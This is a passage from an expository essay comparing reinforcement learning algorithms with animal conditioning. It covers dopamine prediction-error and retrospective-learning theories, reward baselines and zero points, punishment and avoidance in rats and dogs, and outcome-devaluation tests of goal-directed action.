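| 1 / 0 | 0.5 | 56% | 56% |
| 11 / 10 | none | 99.6% | 0.7% |
| 11 / 10 | 10.5 | 56% | 56% |

The average change in θ is 0.25 in every row, so over many small steps all four versions would teach the dog to sit. But without a baseline, a single step can depend almost entirely on what the dog does first. In the third row, a dog that stands once will hardly ever sit again, even though sitting earns more reward. Adding 10 to every outcome doesn't change the preferences a utility function represents, because its zero is arbitrary, but it can greatly affect learning.

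A good baseline is a prediction of the reward, so r − b is also a prediction error. Many algorithms, called actor–critic methods, therefore train a value function (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor) and use the critic's errors to adjust both.

The simulated dog has no critic. Its θ measures how strongly training has pushed it towards sitting, and is not an estimate of anything. In the first example, V settles at 1 because the reward is 1, but θ keeps growing for as long as sitting is rewarded, whether the reward is 1 or 100. An agent that has learned only θ has no values to compare, so it does not have a utility function in the computed sense.

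### Dopamine as a prediction error

Certain neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine, much of it into the striatum, a region involved in learning and selecting actions. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from these neurons in the 1990s, and in 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the neurons' activity matched temporal-difference errors. Starkweather and Uchida, in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*, call the match exceptional.

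*Timing and expectation of reward* summarises how dopamine neurons respond to rewards. They fire a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. If a cue regularly comes before the reward, they gradually start to fire at the cue and stop responding to the reward. If the reward then fails to arrive, they pause at about the time it was due. These three responses correspond to the errors in the corridor, which are positive on an unexpected entry, zero when everything goes as predicted, and negative when the last room doesn't give the expected reward.

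The match is also quantitative. According to *Updating dopamine reward signals*, the activity of monkeys' dopamine neurons in a multi-step task closely tracked the difference between the sum of future rewards and the monkeys' prediction of it. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* cites about two dozen papers on prediction errors in monkeys. It also cites Olds and Milner's experiments, in which rats pressed a lever to send current to their brains, as early evidence that dopamine neurons are involved in reward.

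Recordings alone can't show that dopamine causes learning, because dopamine might only accompany it. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* cites experiments that used light to control dopamine neurons. It also describes a possible mechanism where dopamine changes the strength of the connections that carry information from the cortex to the striatum. This mechanism resembles an actor–critic method, in which one error signal adjusts both the values and the policy.

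On this theory, a burst of dopamine corresponds to the whole prediction error, not to r alone. A dog that gets an unexpected biscuit should have a large burst, and a dog that fully expected the same biscuit should have almost none, even if both want it equally. The size of the burst is therefore a poor guide to how much a dog wants the biscuit. Whether dopamine is scaled in units of utility is a separate question.

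The error may also depend on more than past pairings. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) found that rats' dopamine neurons responded to cues that had never come with a reward but whose value the rats could infer. For example, a rat that learns that a bell comes before a light, and later that the light comes before food, can infer that the bell predicts food. The corridor agent could not make this inference, because it learns a room's value only by passing through the room.

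Much of this evidence comes from classical conditioning, in which the reward arrives regardless of what the animal does. This evidence shows how animals learn to expect rewards, which is only part of how a dog learns to sit.

### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues argued in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022) that dopamine does not signal this kind of prediction error. A prediction-error learner has to predict what will follow each of a great many cues. An animal could instead wait for something important, such as food, and then search its memory for what came before. If a tone comes before food more often than chance would explain, the tone may be the cause.

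The animal can then turn this into a prediction with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Suppose an animal gets 10 drops of sugar water in an hour, 9 of them after a tone, and the tone sounds 12 times. The tone came before 90% of the drops. Multiplying that by the ratio of drops to tones gives the share of tones followed by a drop, 0.9 × 10/12 = 75%. Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine signals whether an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

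The two theories usually predict the same dopamine signals, so Jeong and colleagues devised eleven tests in mice for which the predictions differ. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the first drops should produce the largest response, since they are the most surprising. Instead, the response grew with experience in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not need to learn that sugar was good.

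Another test increased the delay between a tone and the sugar from three seconds to nine. A later reward has a lower discounted value, so the dopamine response to the tone should have fallen. The mice quickly learned the new timing, but the response did not change significantly. In a third test, the mice heard two cues in a row before the sugar, and the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. The temporal-difference model predicted that the mice would learn nothing, but all of them learned.

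Jeong and colleagues say their theory is compatible with prediction errors in general, and it includes errors about how often events occur. They also admit they can't rule out every temporal-difference model. Such a model's predictions depend on what the mouse treats as a state, and a modeller can choose the states freely. Similarly, a modeller with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes can fit a utility function to any behaviour.

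*Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* (Garr, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case from experiments on rats. Qian and colleagues then tested the retrospective theory on 30 mice. Water followed one odour, A, 75% of the time. The experimenters later gave some mice extra water without warning, and gave others the same extra water after a different odour, C. In both groups, odour A now came before only half of the rewards, so a rule based on that fraction should give the same result for both groups.

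The mice that got unannounced water licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell. The mice that got the extra water after odour C licked as much after odour A as before, and their dopamine response to odour A fell less.

Qian and colleagues explain this with temporal-difference learning. The error at odour A is the value after the odour minus the value just before it. If waiting is worth 0.1 and the odour raises the value to 0.7, the error is about 0.6. If water might arrive at any moment, waiting may be worth 0.4, so the same odour produces an error of only 0.3. Water that always follows odour C raises the value of waiting less, because it is still some seconds away when C arrives.

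This explanation requires the mouse to represent the time between trials, and a simpler model without states for that time failed. Besides using states they had designed, Qian and colleagues used temporal-difference errors to train neural networks on only the sequence of odours and rewards. The networks developed similar states by themselves, which partly answers the objection that a modeller can pick states to fit the data.

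*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the retrospective theory by suggesting that mice might treat odours A and C as similar, since both lead to water. In the group that smelled C, an odour still came before every reward, and this general association between odour and reward could protect the response to A.

### How much each reward teaches

The dispute also concerns the learning rate, α, which the modeller sets as a constant in the simplest models. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes older psychological theories in which learning depends on attention, which may increase either for cues that predict reliably or for cues whose consequences are uncertain.

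Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* that the time between rewards also affects how much mice learn from each one. The mice heard a short tone and then got sugar water. They began licking in anticipation after 94 trials on average when trials were about 60 seconds apart, but after only 8.8 when trials were about 600 seconds apart. Learning took roughly an hour and a half in both cases, so removing nine out of ten trials did not slow it down.

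The pattern held for gaps of 30 and 300 seconds, but only partly for gaps of an hour, when the mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3. Burke and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. For example, mice that got only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned no faster per trial than those that got fifty.

The retrospective model predicts this result because it updates the association when a reward arrives, and makes a larger update when rewards are rare. The temporal-difference model that Burke and colleagues tested did not reproduce the result, even with its best settings, though a different temporal-difference model might do better. Several of these researchers also worked on the 2022 paper. For now, each side has results that the other's standard model explains poorly.

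According to both theories of dopamine, reward changes what a mouse expects. The theories differ on whether the mouse mainly learns a value for each cue or a map of what causes what. Stored values would help the mouse qualify as having a utility function in the computed sense, but only if it chooses by comparing them. A causal map would make it easier for the mouse to act for the sake of an outcome. Neither theory by itself shows that the mouse chooses by comparing values or that it acts for the sake of an outcome.

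### Many time horizons

An agent usually has a single discount factor, whereas brains seem to have many. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded 50 dopamine neurons in mice that smelled one of four odours. Each odour predicted water after a different delay, from 0.6 to 9.4 seconds. The neurons responded less to odours that predicted longer delays, but some discounted the future much more steeply than others. A neuron's discount factor in this task was correlated with its discount factor in a second task, so the discount factor seems to be a property of the cell.

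A learner with several discount factors can separate the size of a reward from its delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1, the same as an immediate reward of 8.1. With γ = 0.5, the delayed reward is worth 2.5 and the immediate one is still worth 8.1, so a learner with both estimates can tell them apart.

Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, found that the time horizon of dopamine signals about reward varies across the striatum. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, describe dopamine neurons as a map of future rewards, whereas standard temporal-difference learning estimates only the discounted average of those rewards. If this is right, an animal's dopamine neurons carry many estimates rather than one value function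 that we could read off, and something else must combine those estimates before the animal chooses.

Dopamine also carries information about things other than reward. *Dopaminergic computations for perceptual decisions* reports that mouse dopamine neurons encoded sensory, motor and cognitive variables while the mice judged what they saw. If some of the movement-related signals are prediction errors too, they could strengthen an action just because the animal keeps repeating it, even without reward. A typical reinforcement learning program, by contrast, has one reward number and uses the same rule to adjust every weight in response to it.

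### Does a network ever get a reward?

In basic reinforcement learning, as Sam Ringer (2022) describes it in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, the reward function scores the model's actions only after the model has taken them, usually over many episodes. The scores go to the algorithm that changes the weights, and the model never observes them. Ringer therefore argues that it is wrong to say, as people often do, that the program gets reward as a dog gets biscuits and learns to act so as to get more.

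Ringer asks us to imagine training from the model's point of view, as if it were conscious. It wakes up with no memories, does various things and falls unconscious. Then it wakes up again with no memories and slightly different inclinations.

Ringer therefore proposes a different dog analogy. A trainer tells a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. After enough generations, the dogs sit on command, but "No dog ever gets given a biscuit." He concludes that we should think of reward as selecting behaviour, not as an incentive for it.

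One objection from readers of the essay is that a dog's brain doesn't get the biscuit either, since the biscuit goes into the stomach and only signals from the tongue and nose reach the brain. Neither the brain nor the network takes in a desirable object, but a signal that depends on behaviour changes both, so they are alike whichever of these counts as getting a reward. Ringer contrasts the network with the whole dog, but the network should be compared with the parts of the brain that learn.

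Breeding also works differently from gradient-based training. A breeder only needs to know which dogs sit, not why. A policy-gradient algorithm calculates how each weight in a single network affected the probability of the action, and uses this to adjust the weights. A closer analogy would be a surgeon who watches one dog's brain while the dog sits, strengthens the connections that made it sit, and wipes its memory before the next trial.

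Small adjustments also limit which networks training can reach from the current one. A policy that would earn more reward may never appear if every path to it passes through worse policies. Evolution has a similar limitation, which is easy to miss if we picture selection as choosing the best dog from a large crowd.

*selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* defends the breeding analogy by noting that breeders control their animals' environments, as engineers choose a model's training text and design its rewards. This is a good reason to compare training with breeding rather than with natural selection, but it doesn't answer the objection that only one network is being adjusted. Breeding does describe the methods that try many policies, keep the best and vary them.

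Ringer's account also fits some algorithms better than others. In an actor–critic method, the critic learns directly from rewards and often shares weights with the policy. Some planning programs choose actions by predicting the rewards of simulated futures. A decision transformer, a network trained on records of past behaviour, takes a desired amount of reward as an input.

In most actor–critic systems, the policy selects actions without observing the reward. So "the model" receives reward only if the term covers the critic and the learning algorithm as well as the policy. We normally count a dog's dopamine neurons as part of the dog, so the fairest comparison for a dog is the whole training system, which receives the reward.

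The difference in memory best supports Ringer. A dog can remember that it sat yesterday and got a biscuit, and it may expect another one today. An ordinary policy network keeps no separate record of earlier episodes. Its weights contain information about the past, as a dog's altered connections do, but they may only make sitting more likely without recording that a reward followed it. A newly trained dog therefore has the information it needs to sit in order to get a biscuit, while a simple policy network may not.

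Ringer goes further and says that a trained model's goal obviously won't be to get more reward, because the model never sees the reward, but that doesn't follow. People never receive evolutionary fitness as a signal, yet someone who has read about it could decide to pursue it. A network might likewise learn from clues in its input to represent the process that scores it, so we need experiments to find out what a trained policy pursues.

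### Lifelong learning and the number of trials

A dog keeps learning for as long as it lives, but engineers usually stop changing a network's weights when they put it to use, and often stop calculating rewards as well. These differences don't depend on any theory of dopamine.

When Qian and colleagues stopped giving mice water after odour A, the mice's anticipatory licking declined over three sessions, and it recovered when the water was restored. If the simulated dog's weight were frozen once the dog sat 95% of the time, the dog would keep sitting 95% of the time, whatever happened afterwards. A language model with fixed weights is more flexible, because its input includes the earlier part of the conversation, which can change what it does next. But the conversation leaves its weights unchanged.

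Animals also tend to need much less practice. Park, Islam and colleagues (2022) argue in *Hippocampus-Inspired Cognitive Architecture (HICA) for Operant Conditioning* that, for this reason, machine reinforcement learning resembles evolution more than operant conditioning. They cite AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learned to play the video game *StarCraft II*, and say that such training sometimes takes more than 200 years of experience. They also point out that trained policies can be brittle. One program that had learned the game *Breakout* played badly after someone moved its paddle a few pixels.

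This comparison does not account for the animal's head start. A mouse already has senses, muscles and a liking for sugar when it enters the laboratory, whereas a game-playing program may start with random weights. Park and colleagues propose a virtual Skinner box as a fairer test. Simulated animals first learn basic skills, such as collecting food and avoiding predators, with as much training as they need. They then encounter an unfamiliar lever and light, and pass if they learn to use them in fewer than about ten trials.

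Burke and colleagues' mice would pass a test of that length with ten minutes between trials, but not with one minute. Their task was also easier, since the sugar came whether or not they licked. The number of trials is a poor measure of how efficiently a mouse learns unless we also know the time between trials. For a standard training program, the time between games doesn't affect how much it learns from each one. If it plays ten times as many games in an hour, it has ten times as much experience to learn from, which is one way engineers can make up for how little it learns from each game.

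## Punishment in animals and negative reward in machines

Trainers and engineers use penalties as well as rewards. In a reinforcement learning program, a penalty is just a negative number, and the learning rule handles −1 in the same way as +1, although where the engineer sets zero on the reward scale can matter a lot. Animals learn several things at once from a punishment such as a shock, and treating it as a negative reward accounts for only some of them.

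### Moving the zero in a machine

If an engineer adds a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends, the agent collects an extra c at each step whatever it does. Every value therefore changes by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and c = −5, every value falls by 50. The differences between values stay the same, so the best policy does too, even if every reward is now negative.

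This no longer holds if the agent can end the task. In the three-room corridor, the agent could walk out for a reward of 10 or take 2 from the cupboard, and either choice ended the game. Suppose it can also stay inside for as long as it likes. With γ = 0.9, its returns are:

| Added to every reward | Cupboard | Walk out | Stay forever | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8.1 | 0 | Walk out |
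| −5 | −3 | −5.45 | −50 | Cupboard |
| +2 | 4 | 13.52 | 20 | Stay forever |

The agent should take the quickest exit when every step subtracts 5 from its total reward, and never leave when every step adds an extra 2. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of test tasks for learning algorithms, includes an even simpler case in which an agent can move back and forth between two states or enter a third, which ends the episode. It should keep moving between the first two if every reward is +1, and enter the third at once if every reward is −1.

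Engineers have run into this problem by accident. In one method of training a program to imitate an expert, a second network scores how closely each move resembles the expert's, and the score serves as the reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that one common scoring formula never gives a negative number, so an agent can collect more reward by going in loops than by finishing. In their example, the expert reaches the goal in two moves. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that doubles back once on the way collects over a third more reward than the expert. Another common formula gives only negative numbers, which encourages agents to end the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the first effect survival bias and the second termination bias.

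This is consistent with the rule that a utility function's zero is arbitrary. That rule allows us to add the same number to the utility of every history, but adding c to every step adds more to long histories than to short ones. To keep the agent's preferences unchanged, the engineer would have to treat the end of the game as a state that goes on forever and add c there too. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that when engineers infer rewards from people's preferences, the rewards may fit those preferences equally well whatever constant is added to every step, even though the constant can determine whether the agent should end the task.

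Adding a constant to every reward can also change how an agent learns, even when it doesn't change the best policy. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) found that lowering all rewards makes value-learning agents explore more, and that raising them makes agents stick to actions they already know. If an agent's value estimates start at zero and every action it tries gives a reward of about −5, the actions it hasn't tried always look better.

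### Rewards below the average

With a baseline like the simulated dog's, even a positive reward works as a penalty if it is below the average. Common algorithms for training language models subtract the batch's average reward from each reward. Suppose a batch contains eight answers to maths problems, six of them right, and right answers score +1 while wrong ones score −1. The average is 0.5, so a right answer counts as +0.5 and a wrong one as −1.5.

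Raising the probability of a model's right answers has different effects from lowering the probability of its wrong ones. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trained two language models on 7,500 maths problems, with eight attempts at each. One version of each model learned only from its right answers and another only from its wrong ones. For the larger model, learning only from right answers improved first attempts but made answers less varied. When allowed more than eight attempts at a problem, this version solved fewer problems than the untrained model. The version that learned only from wrong answers also improved on first attempts, and it did at least as well as the untrained model when both had 256 attempts.

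Raising the probability of one answer lowers the probability of all the others, including other right ones. When a penalty makes a wrong answer less likely, the lost probability moves to the alternatives, mostly those that were already likely. So the penalties worked well because the model already had a reasonable chance of producing good answers.

Solomon's *Punishment* (1964) drew a similar contrast for rats. A rat that gets a shock unless it runs down an alley learns what to do, while a rat that gets a shock for running learns what not to do and can avoid the shock by doing almost anything else.

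### The puzzle of avoidance

Part of Solomon's definition of a punisher is that an animal rejects it when the alternative is no stimulus. This gives reward a natural zero point for animals, which is the absence of a stimulus. But animals also learn to do things that are followed by no stimulus. If a light comes on a few seconds before a shock, a dog will learn to jump over a barrier when it sees the light. A dog that jumps in time gets neither shock nor food, so it is unclear what reinforces the jump. Behaviourists did not want to explain the jump by a shock that never occurred.

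*Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) reviews attempts to solve this puzzle. The most influential was Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory. In this theory, the dog first learns to fear the light because shocks follow it. Jumping then gets the dog away from the light or turns it off, and the drop in fear reinforces the jump, while avoiding the shock is only a by-product.

The temporal-difference rule gives a similar answer, with value in place of fear. Suppose a shock is worth −1 and the light has acquired a value of −0.8. If the dog jumps and nothing happens, the prediction error is 0 − (−0.8) = +0.8, which strengthens jumping as a reward would. Lloyd and Dayan (2016), in *Safety out of control*, distinguish "better" states from "good" ones. The far side of the barrier is only "better", because its value of 0 is higher than the light's −0.8 but not positive.

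Some of Solomon's dogs behaved in a way that Mowrer's theory didn't predict. After they had learned to jump at the sound of a buzzer, Solomon and his colleagues switched off the shock device and sounded the buzzer repeatedly. This should have removed the fear, but the dogs went on jumping for a long time. Rats also learn to avoid shocks that come at fixed intervals with no warning, although a defender of Mowrer can reply that the passing of time is itself a warning. And animals learn to avoid shocks even when their response doesn't turn the warning signal off.

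An actor–critic program could behave like Solomon's dogs. As it gets better at avoiding the shock, the value of the buzzer rises towards zero, so the prediction errors shrink to zero. The policy then stops changing, and the program keeps jumping even though nothing reinforces the jumping any more.

Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed instead that the dog prefers no shock to a shock, and expects a shock if it stays and none if it jumps. Because it always jumps, it never finds out that staying has become safe. This theory correctly predicts that avoidance weakens if an experimenter blocks the escape route while the signal sounds and the animal discovers that no shock follows. The actor–critic program would learn little from this, since it has already stopped predicting a shock. Seligman and Johnston's theory does not explain why fear can return when the animal can't escape. Peter Lovibond's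 later version does, because it holds that expecting a shock causes the fear.

If Seligman and Johnston are right, the dog has a utility function in the goal sense, at least for shocks. But some avoidance may require much less than a utility function. Robert Bolles argued that a frightened animal falls back on its species' built-in defences, such as fleeing or freezing. Like the Brelands' pigs, rats bring instinctive behaviour to their training, and they learn to avoid a shock much faster when they have to run than when they have to move their tails.

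### When a small reward disappoints

If getting nothing can reward an animal that expects a shock, a small reward might punish one that expects a large reward. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* describes a 1928 experiment in which rats ran a maze for bran mash and then found sunflower seeds instead, which they liked less. They entered more blind alleys and slowed down, becoming slower than rats that had been getting seeds all along.

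Leo Crespi found the same in 1942 when he varied the amount of food. Rats that had run down an alley for a large reward slowed down after he switched them to a small one, until they were slower than rats that had only ever had the small one. Crespi called this the depression effect and the opposite result, after a switch to a larger reward, the elation effect, according to *The Crespi Effect* (Di Lollo and Lumsden, 1962). The elation effect has been harder to reproduce, but *The effect of chlorpromazine on the depression effect* ranks the depression effect among the most reliable in rat psychology.

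A utility function defined only on amounts of food does not easily explain this result. It implies that both groups of rats should be equally willing to run, since they face the same alley with the same food at the end. One fix is to measure each reward from a reference point, e, which is the amount the rat expects. If utility is x − e, where x is the amount received, a rat that gets two pellets has a utility of −8 if it expected ten and 0 if it expected two.

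This goes too far, because a rat that always gets ten pellets would also have a utility of 0, and such rats run faster than rats that always get two. The amount itself must count as well:

U = x + k(x − e)

With k = 0.5, rats that always get ten pellets score 10 and rats that always get two score 2. A rat switched from ten to two scores 2 + 0.5 × (−8) = −2 at first. If e then moves towards what the rat gets, as V did in the simple learning rule, the score rises to 2. This fits *Reward magnitude shifts*, which reports that the switched rats run as fast as those that always get two after a fairly small number of further runs.

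The repair is legitimate if the observer specifies beforehand how the rat's expectation, e, changes, because the theory can then be proved wrong. But two pellets then no longer have a single utility. The repair also makes von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries hard to apply, because what a rat expects depends on the lottery. For example, "two pellets when expecting ten" can't be a certain prize, because a rat that knows it will get two pellets doesn't expect ten.

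It is also possible that the rats' preferences never changed. For a program with a baseline of 10, a reward of 2 would act as a penalty and make it less likely to run, whatever its preferences. Running speed can't settle this because it doesn't measure a choice between foods. Different measures can even disagree. In *Striatal Activity and Reward Relativity*, rats were slower to begin a trial for the smaller reward when the session also contained larger ones, but quicker to enter the food cup.

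Results on licking are harder to explain as a weakened habit of running. *Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions* reports that mice switched from 32% to 4% sugar water licked in shorter bursts than mice that had always had 4%. The difference soon disappeared in mice that experimenters picked up in a tunnel but lasted longer in mice picked up by the tail. So an animal's response to a reward can depend on what it had before and perhaps on its mood, and a utility function over amounts of sugar leaves out both.

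### Suppressed or erased?

The simulated dog's whole policy is one weight, so a penalty for sitting lowers the same number that rewards for sitting had raised. A large enough penalty erases the training completely. Thorndike at first thought that punishment weakened the connection between a situation and a response in much the same way, but he later changed his mind.

Skinner reported in 1938 that when a lever no longer gave food, slapping rats' paws for pressing it made them press less for a while. They then caught up, pressing about as many times in total as rats that weren't slapped. William Estes got similar results with shocks in 1944, and later wrote that theories in which punishers directly weaken associations had not fared well.

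Solomon thought that psychologists had turned these results into a legend. He pointed out that as shocks increase from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes, their effect goes from none, through temporary and partial suppression, to complete suppression with no visible recovery. The effects of mild punishment can also last if the animal has another way to get what it wants. John Whiting and Mowrer rewarded rats for taking one route to food, then punished them for taking it. When they opened a new, safe route, the rats never used the old one again.

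However, an animal can stop doing something without forgetting how to do it. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, describe rats that learned to press a lever for food in one box and then got shocks for pressing it in another. They stopped, but started again when experimenters returned them to the first box or put them in a third. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* notes that the same happens when experimenters stop a behaviour by withholding the reward, so the relapse is not specific to punishment.

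Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, ran an experiment like Estes's and also found that pressing changed when they added or removed shocks. They deny that this makes punishment fundamentally different from reward. The effects of reward also fade when the reward stops, so they consider it a mistake to compare temporary punishment with permanent reward.

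Punishment differs more clearly from negative reward in animals that have already learned to run from a shock. If an experimenter then gives them the same shock for running, they may run more, at least at first. In an experiment that Solomon describes, rats with this training stopped running sooner when they were punished with a loud horn instead of a shock. The effect of a shock therefore depends on how the animal has previously learned to respond to shocks.

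### Fear of the box and of the trainer

A rat that gets a shock for pressing a lever may learn that pressing causes shocks, or it may come to fear the lever or the whole box. It will press less in either case. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by rewarding the rat for pressing either of two levers but giving shocks for pressing only one. A frightened rat presses both less and often freezes, whereas a rat that has learned what pressing does avoids only the lever that causes shocks. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues report that fear plays a larger part early in training, then fades as the rat stops pressing and no longer gets shocked. Church (1963) concluded from earlier experiments that shocks suppress a response more when the response causes them, so fear can't explain the whole effect.

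The trainer is also part of the situation in which an animal is punished, so the animal's fear may spread to the trainer. *Improving dog training methods* summarises a 2019 study in which dogs trained with rewards tended to show a secure attachment to their owners more consistently than other dogs. This result fits that idea, but it is not a direct measure of fear.

### Comparisons of dog training

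Some trainers use electronic collars, or e-collars, which shock a dog by remote control. Cooper, Cracknell and colleagues (2014), in *The Welfare Consequences and Efficacy of Training Pet Dogs*, studied 63 pet dogs with problems such as not coming when called. Industry-approved trainers taught 21 of them with e-collars and another 21 without. Members of a dog trainers' association taught the remaining 21, also without e-collars. Each dog had two 15-minute sessions a day for four or five days. The researchers filmed the sessions and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the dogs' saliva and urine.

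*Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars* compared the same three approaches and found reward-focused training more efficient than the methods that included shocks or hard pulls on the lead. The trainers differed in style as well as equipment, so the collar may not explain the whole difference. The industry had put the e-collar trainers forward as examples of best practice, so poor use of the collars is unlikely to explain the result.

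*Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods* (Johnson and Wynne, 2024) reports the opposite result on a harder problem, stopping dogs from chasing a moving lure. Dogs trained with e-collars stopped chasing within two ten-minute sessions and then held back in three of four tests. Two groups trained with food were still chasing after five sessions and failed all four tests. The e-collar dogs yelped at the shocks, but the researchers saw no other signs of distress in any group.

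These results are compatible. When a dog learns to come, the trainer can reward exactly the behaviour they want. A dog that chases a lure probably already finds the chase rewarding, as pigs may find rooting, and food has to compete with that reward.

*Does training method matter?* (Vieira de Castro et al., 2020) examined the welfare of 92 dogs from seven training schools. Dogs at schools that used unpleasant methods showed more stress behaviour in class and larger rises in cortisol afterwards. Dogs from the schools that used these methods most were also more "pessimistic" in a test of how they respond to an ambiguous cue, such as a bowl placed between a spot that always has food and one that never does. The test took place outside class, which suggests that punishment affected more than the punished behaviour. However, the researchers did not assign dogs to schools at random, so the dogs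 or their owners may have differed to begin with.

None of these measures shows what a dog has learned. A dog that stops chasing may expect a shock if it chases, or it may now be afraid of the lure, the field or the collar. A version of the two-lever experiment could help to separate these explanations. A trainer could let the dog chase two different lures in the same field, with the same collar on, and shock it only for chasing one of them. If the dog still happily chased the other lure, it would not simply be afraid of the field or the collar, though it might still be afraid of the lure that was paired with shocks.

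## Whether a trained animal acts for the sake of the outcome

If a dog keeps sitting when told after its owner runs out of biscuits, it may be sitting out of habit and no longer care about biscuits. But it may still be sitting to get them because it has not realised that they have stopped, or it may be sitting for praise. If each sit used to have a one in ten chance of earning a biscuit, then any ten sits in a row had a 35% chance of earning nothing (0.9¹⁰), so the dog can learn very little from a short run of unrewarded sits.

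If the dog stopped, that wouldn't settle the matter either. A learner that stores only one number for sitting, and doesn't expect any particular outcome, would also stop as that number fell towards zero. To find out whether the dog has a utility function in the goal sense, an experimenter has to change how much the dog wants biscuits, or what it believes sitting will achieve, and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

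### Belief and desire

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defended two criteria they had proposed in 1990. Under these criteria, an animal acts for the sake of an outcome only if its action depends on a belief that the action causes the outcome and on a desire for that outcome. The belief and desire must also combine rationally. A dog that wants a biscuit and believes that sitting brings one should sit, and it should have less reason to sit if it loses either the desire or the belief. Dickinson and Pérez, in *Actions and Habits*, call this reasoning practical inference.

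Heyes and Dickinson use a pigeon to illustrate how such reasoning fails. The pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming. Pigeons tend to peck at such signals, and this one did so on every trial. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the bird pecked. The signal no longer led to food, so the pigeon gradually stopped pecking at it. Once it stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

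The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had objected that an animal in this position might still get food often enough to keep wrongly believing that its approach was working. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this doesn't fit the pigeon's cycle of pecking and holding back. The pigeon got food only when it held back, and getting food made it peck again. A bird that wanted food and understood how to get it would have kept holding back.

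In the wild, approaching a sign of food usually leads to food, so the same pecking would look purposeful. Heyes and Dickinson argue that evolution can make behaviour fit an animal's normal surroundings without giving the animal any beliefs about what its behaviour achieves. Sunflowers, for example, turn towards the light without any such beliefs. An experimenter therefore has to put the animal in a situation where its behaviour no longer has its usual results.

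### Making the food unpleasant

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the standard test of desire, outcome devaluation, in 1981. As Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe it in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the experiment had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. Some of the rats then ate pellets and received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings, they ate fewer pellets. A control group got pellets and injections too, but not close together, so these rats had no reason to blame the pellets.
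3. All the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced any pellets. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the control group.

The lever produced no pellets in the last stage, so the rats never experienced a press followed by a pellet they disliked. If they had, ordinary punishment could have reduced their pressing, and punishment works even on learners that don't anticipate outcomes. Instead, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. Unrewarded pressing declines anyway, but it should decline in both groups, so the evidence is the difference between them.

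In a related experiment by Balleine and colleagues, sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a drink. In one session the drink was sugar water. Half the rats were given lithium chloride immediately afterwards, which made them ill. The rest were given it six hours later, so they still liked sugar water. In a test without any reward the next day, the rats that had fallen ill straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. When sugar water became available again, these rats soon cut down on both actions. An experimenter who had tested them only with sugar water available would have missed the difference between the two actions.

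In a second experiment, some rats tasted the sugar water again after their illness but before the test. These rats also performed the first action less. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a rat may have to taste a food again and learn that it no longer likes it before the change affects actions some way removed from eating. Until then, the same sugar water seems to be worth less for one action than for another, and a utility function that gives sugar water a single number can't describe that. A rat can therefore fail the devaluation test because it hasn't yet discovered that its tastes have changed. The same problem arises when hunger or thirst suddenly changes what a food is worth.

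### Breaking the link between action and food

Contingency degradation tests whether the animal believes its action produces food. The experimenter keeps supplying food but no longer makes it depend on the action. Suppose a rat has a 10% chance of getting a pellet in any second in which it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that the rat also has a 10% chance in seconds when it doesn't press. A rat that was pressing because it believed this produced food should now press less.

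On its own, this test is weaker than it looks. The rat experiences the new arrangement during the test, so a learner that only stores a value for each action would learn that doing something else brings just as much reward. It would slow down too, without any belief about causes.

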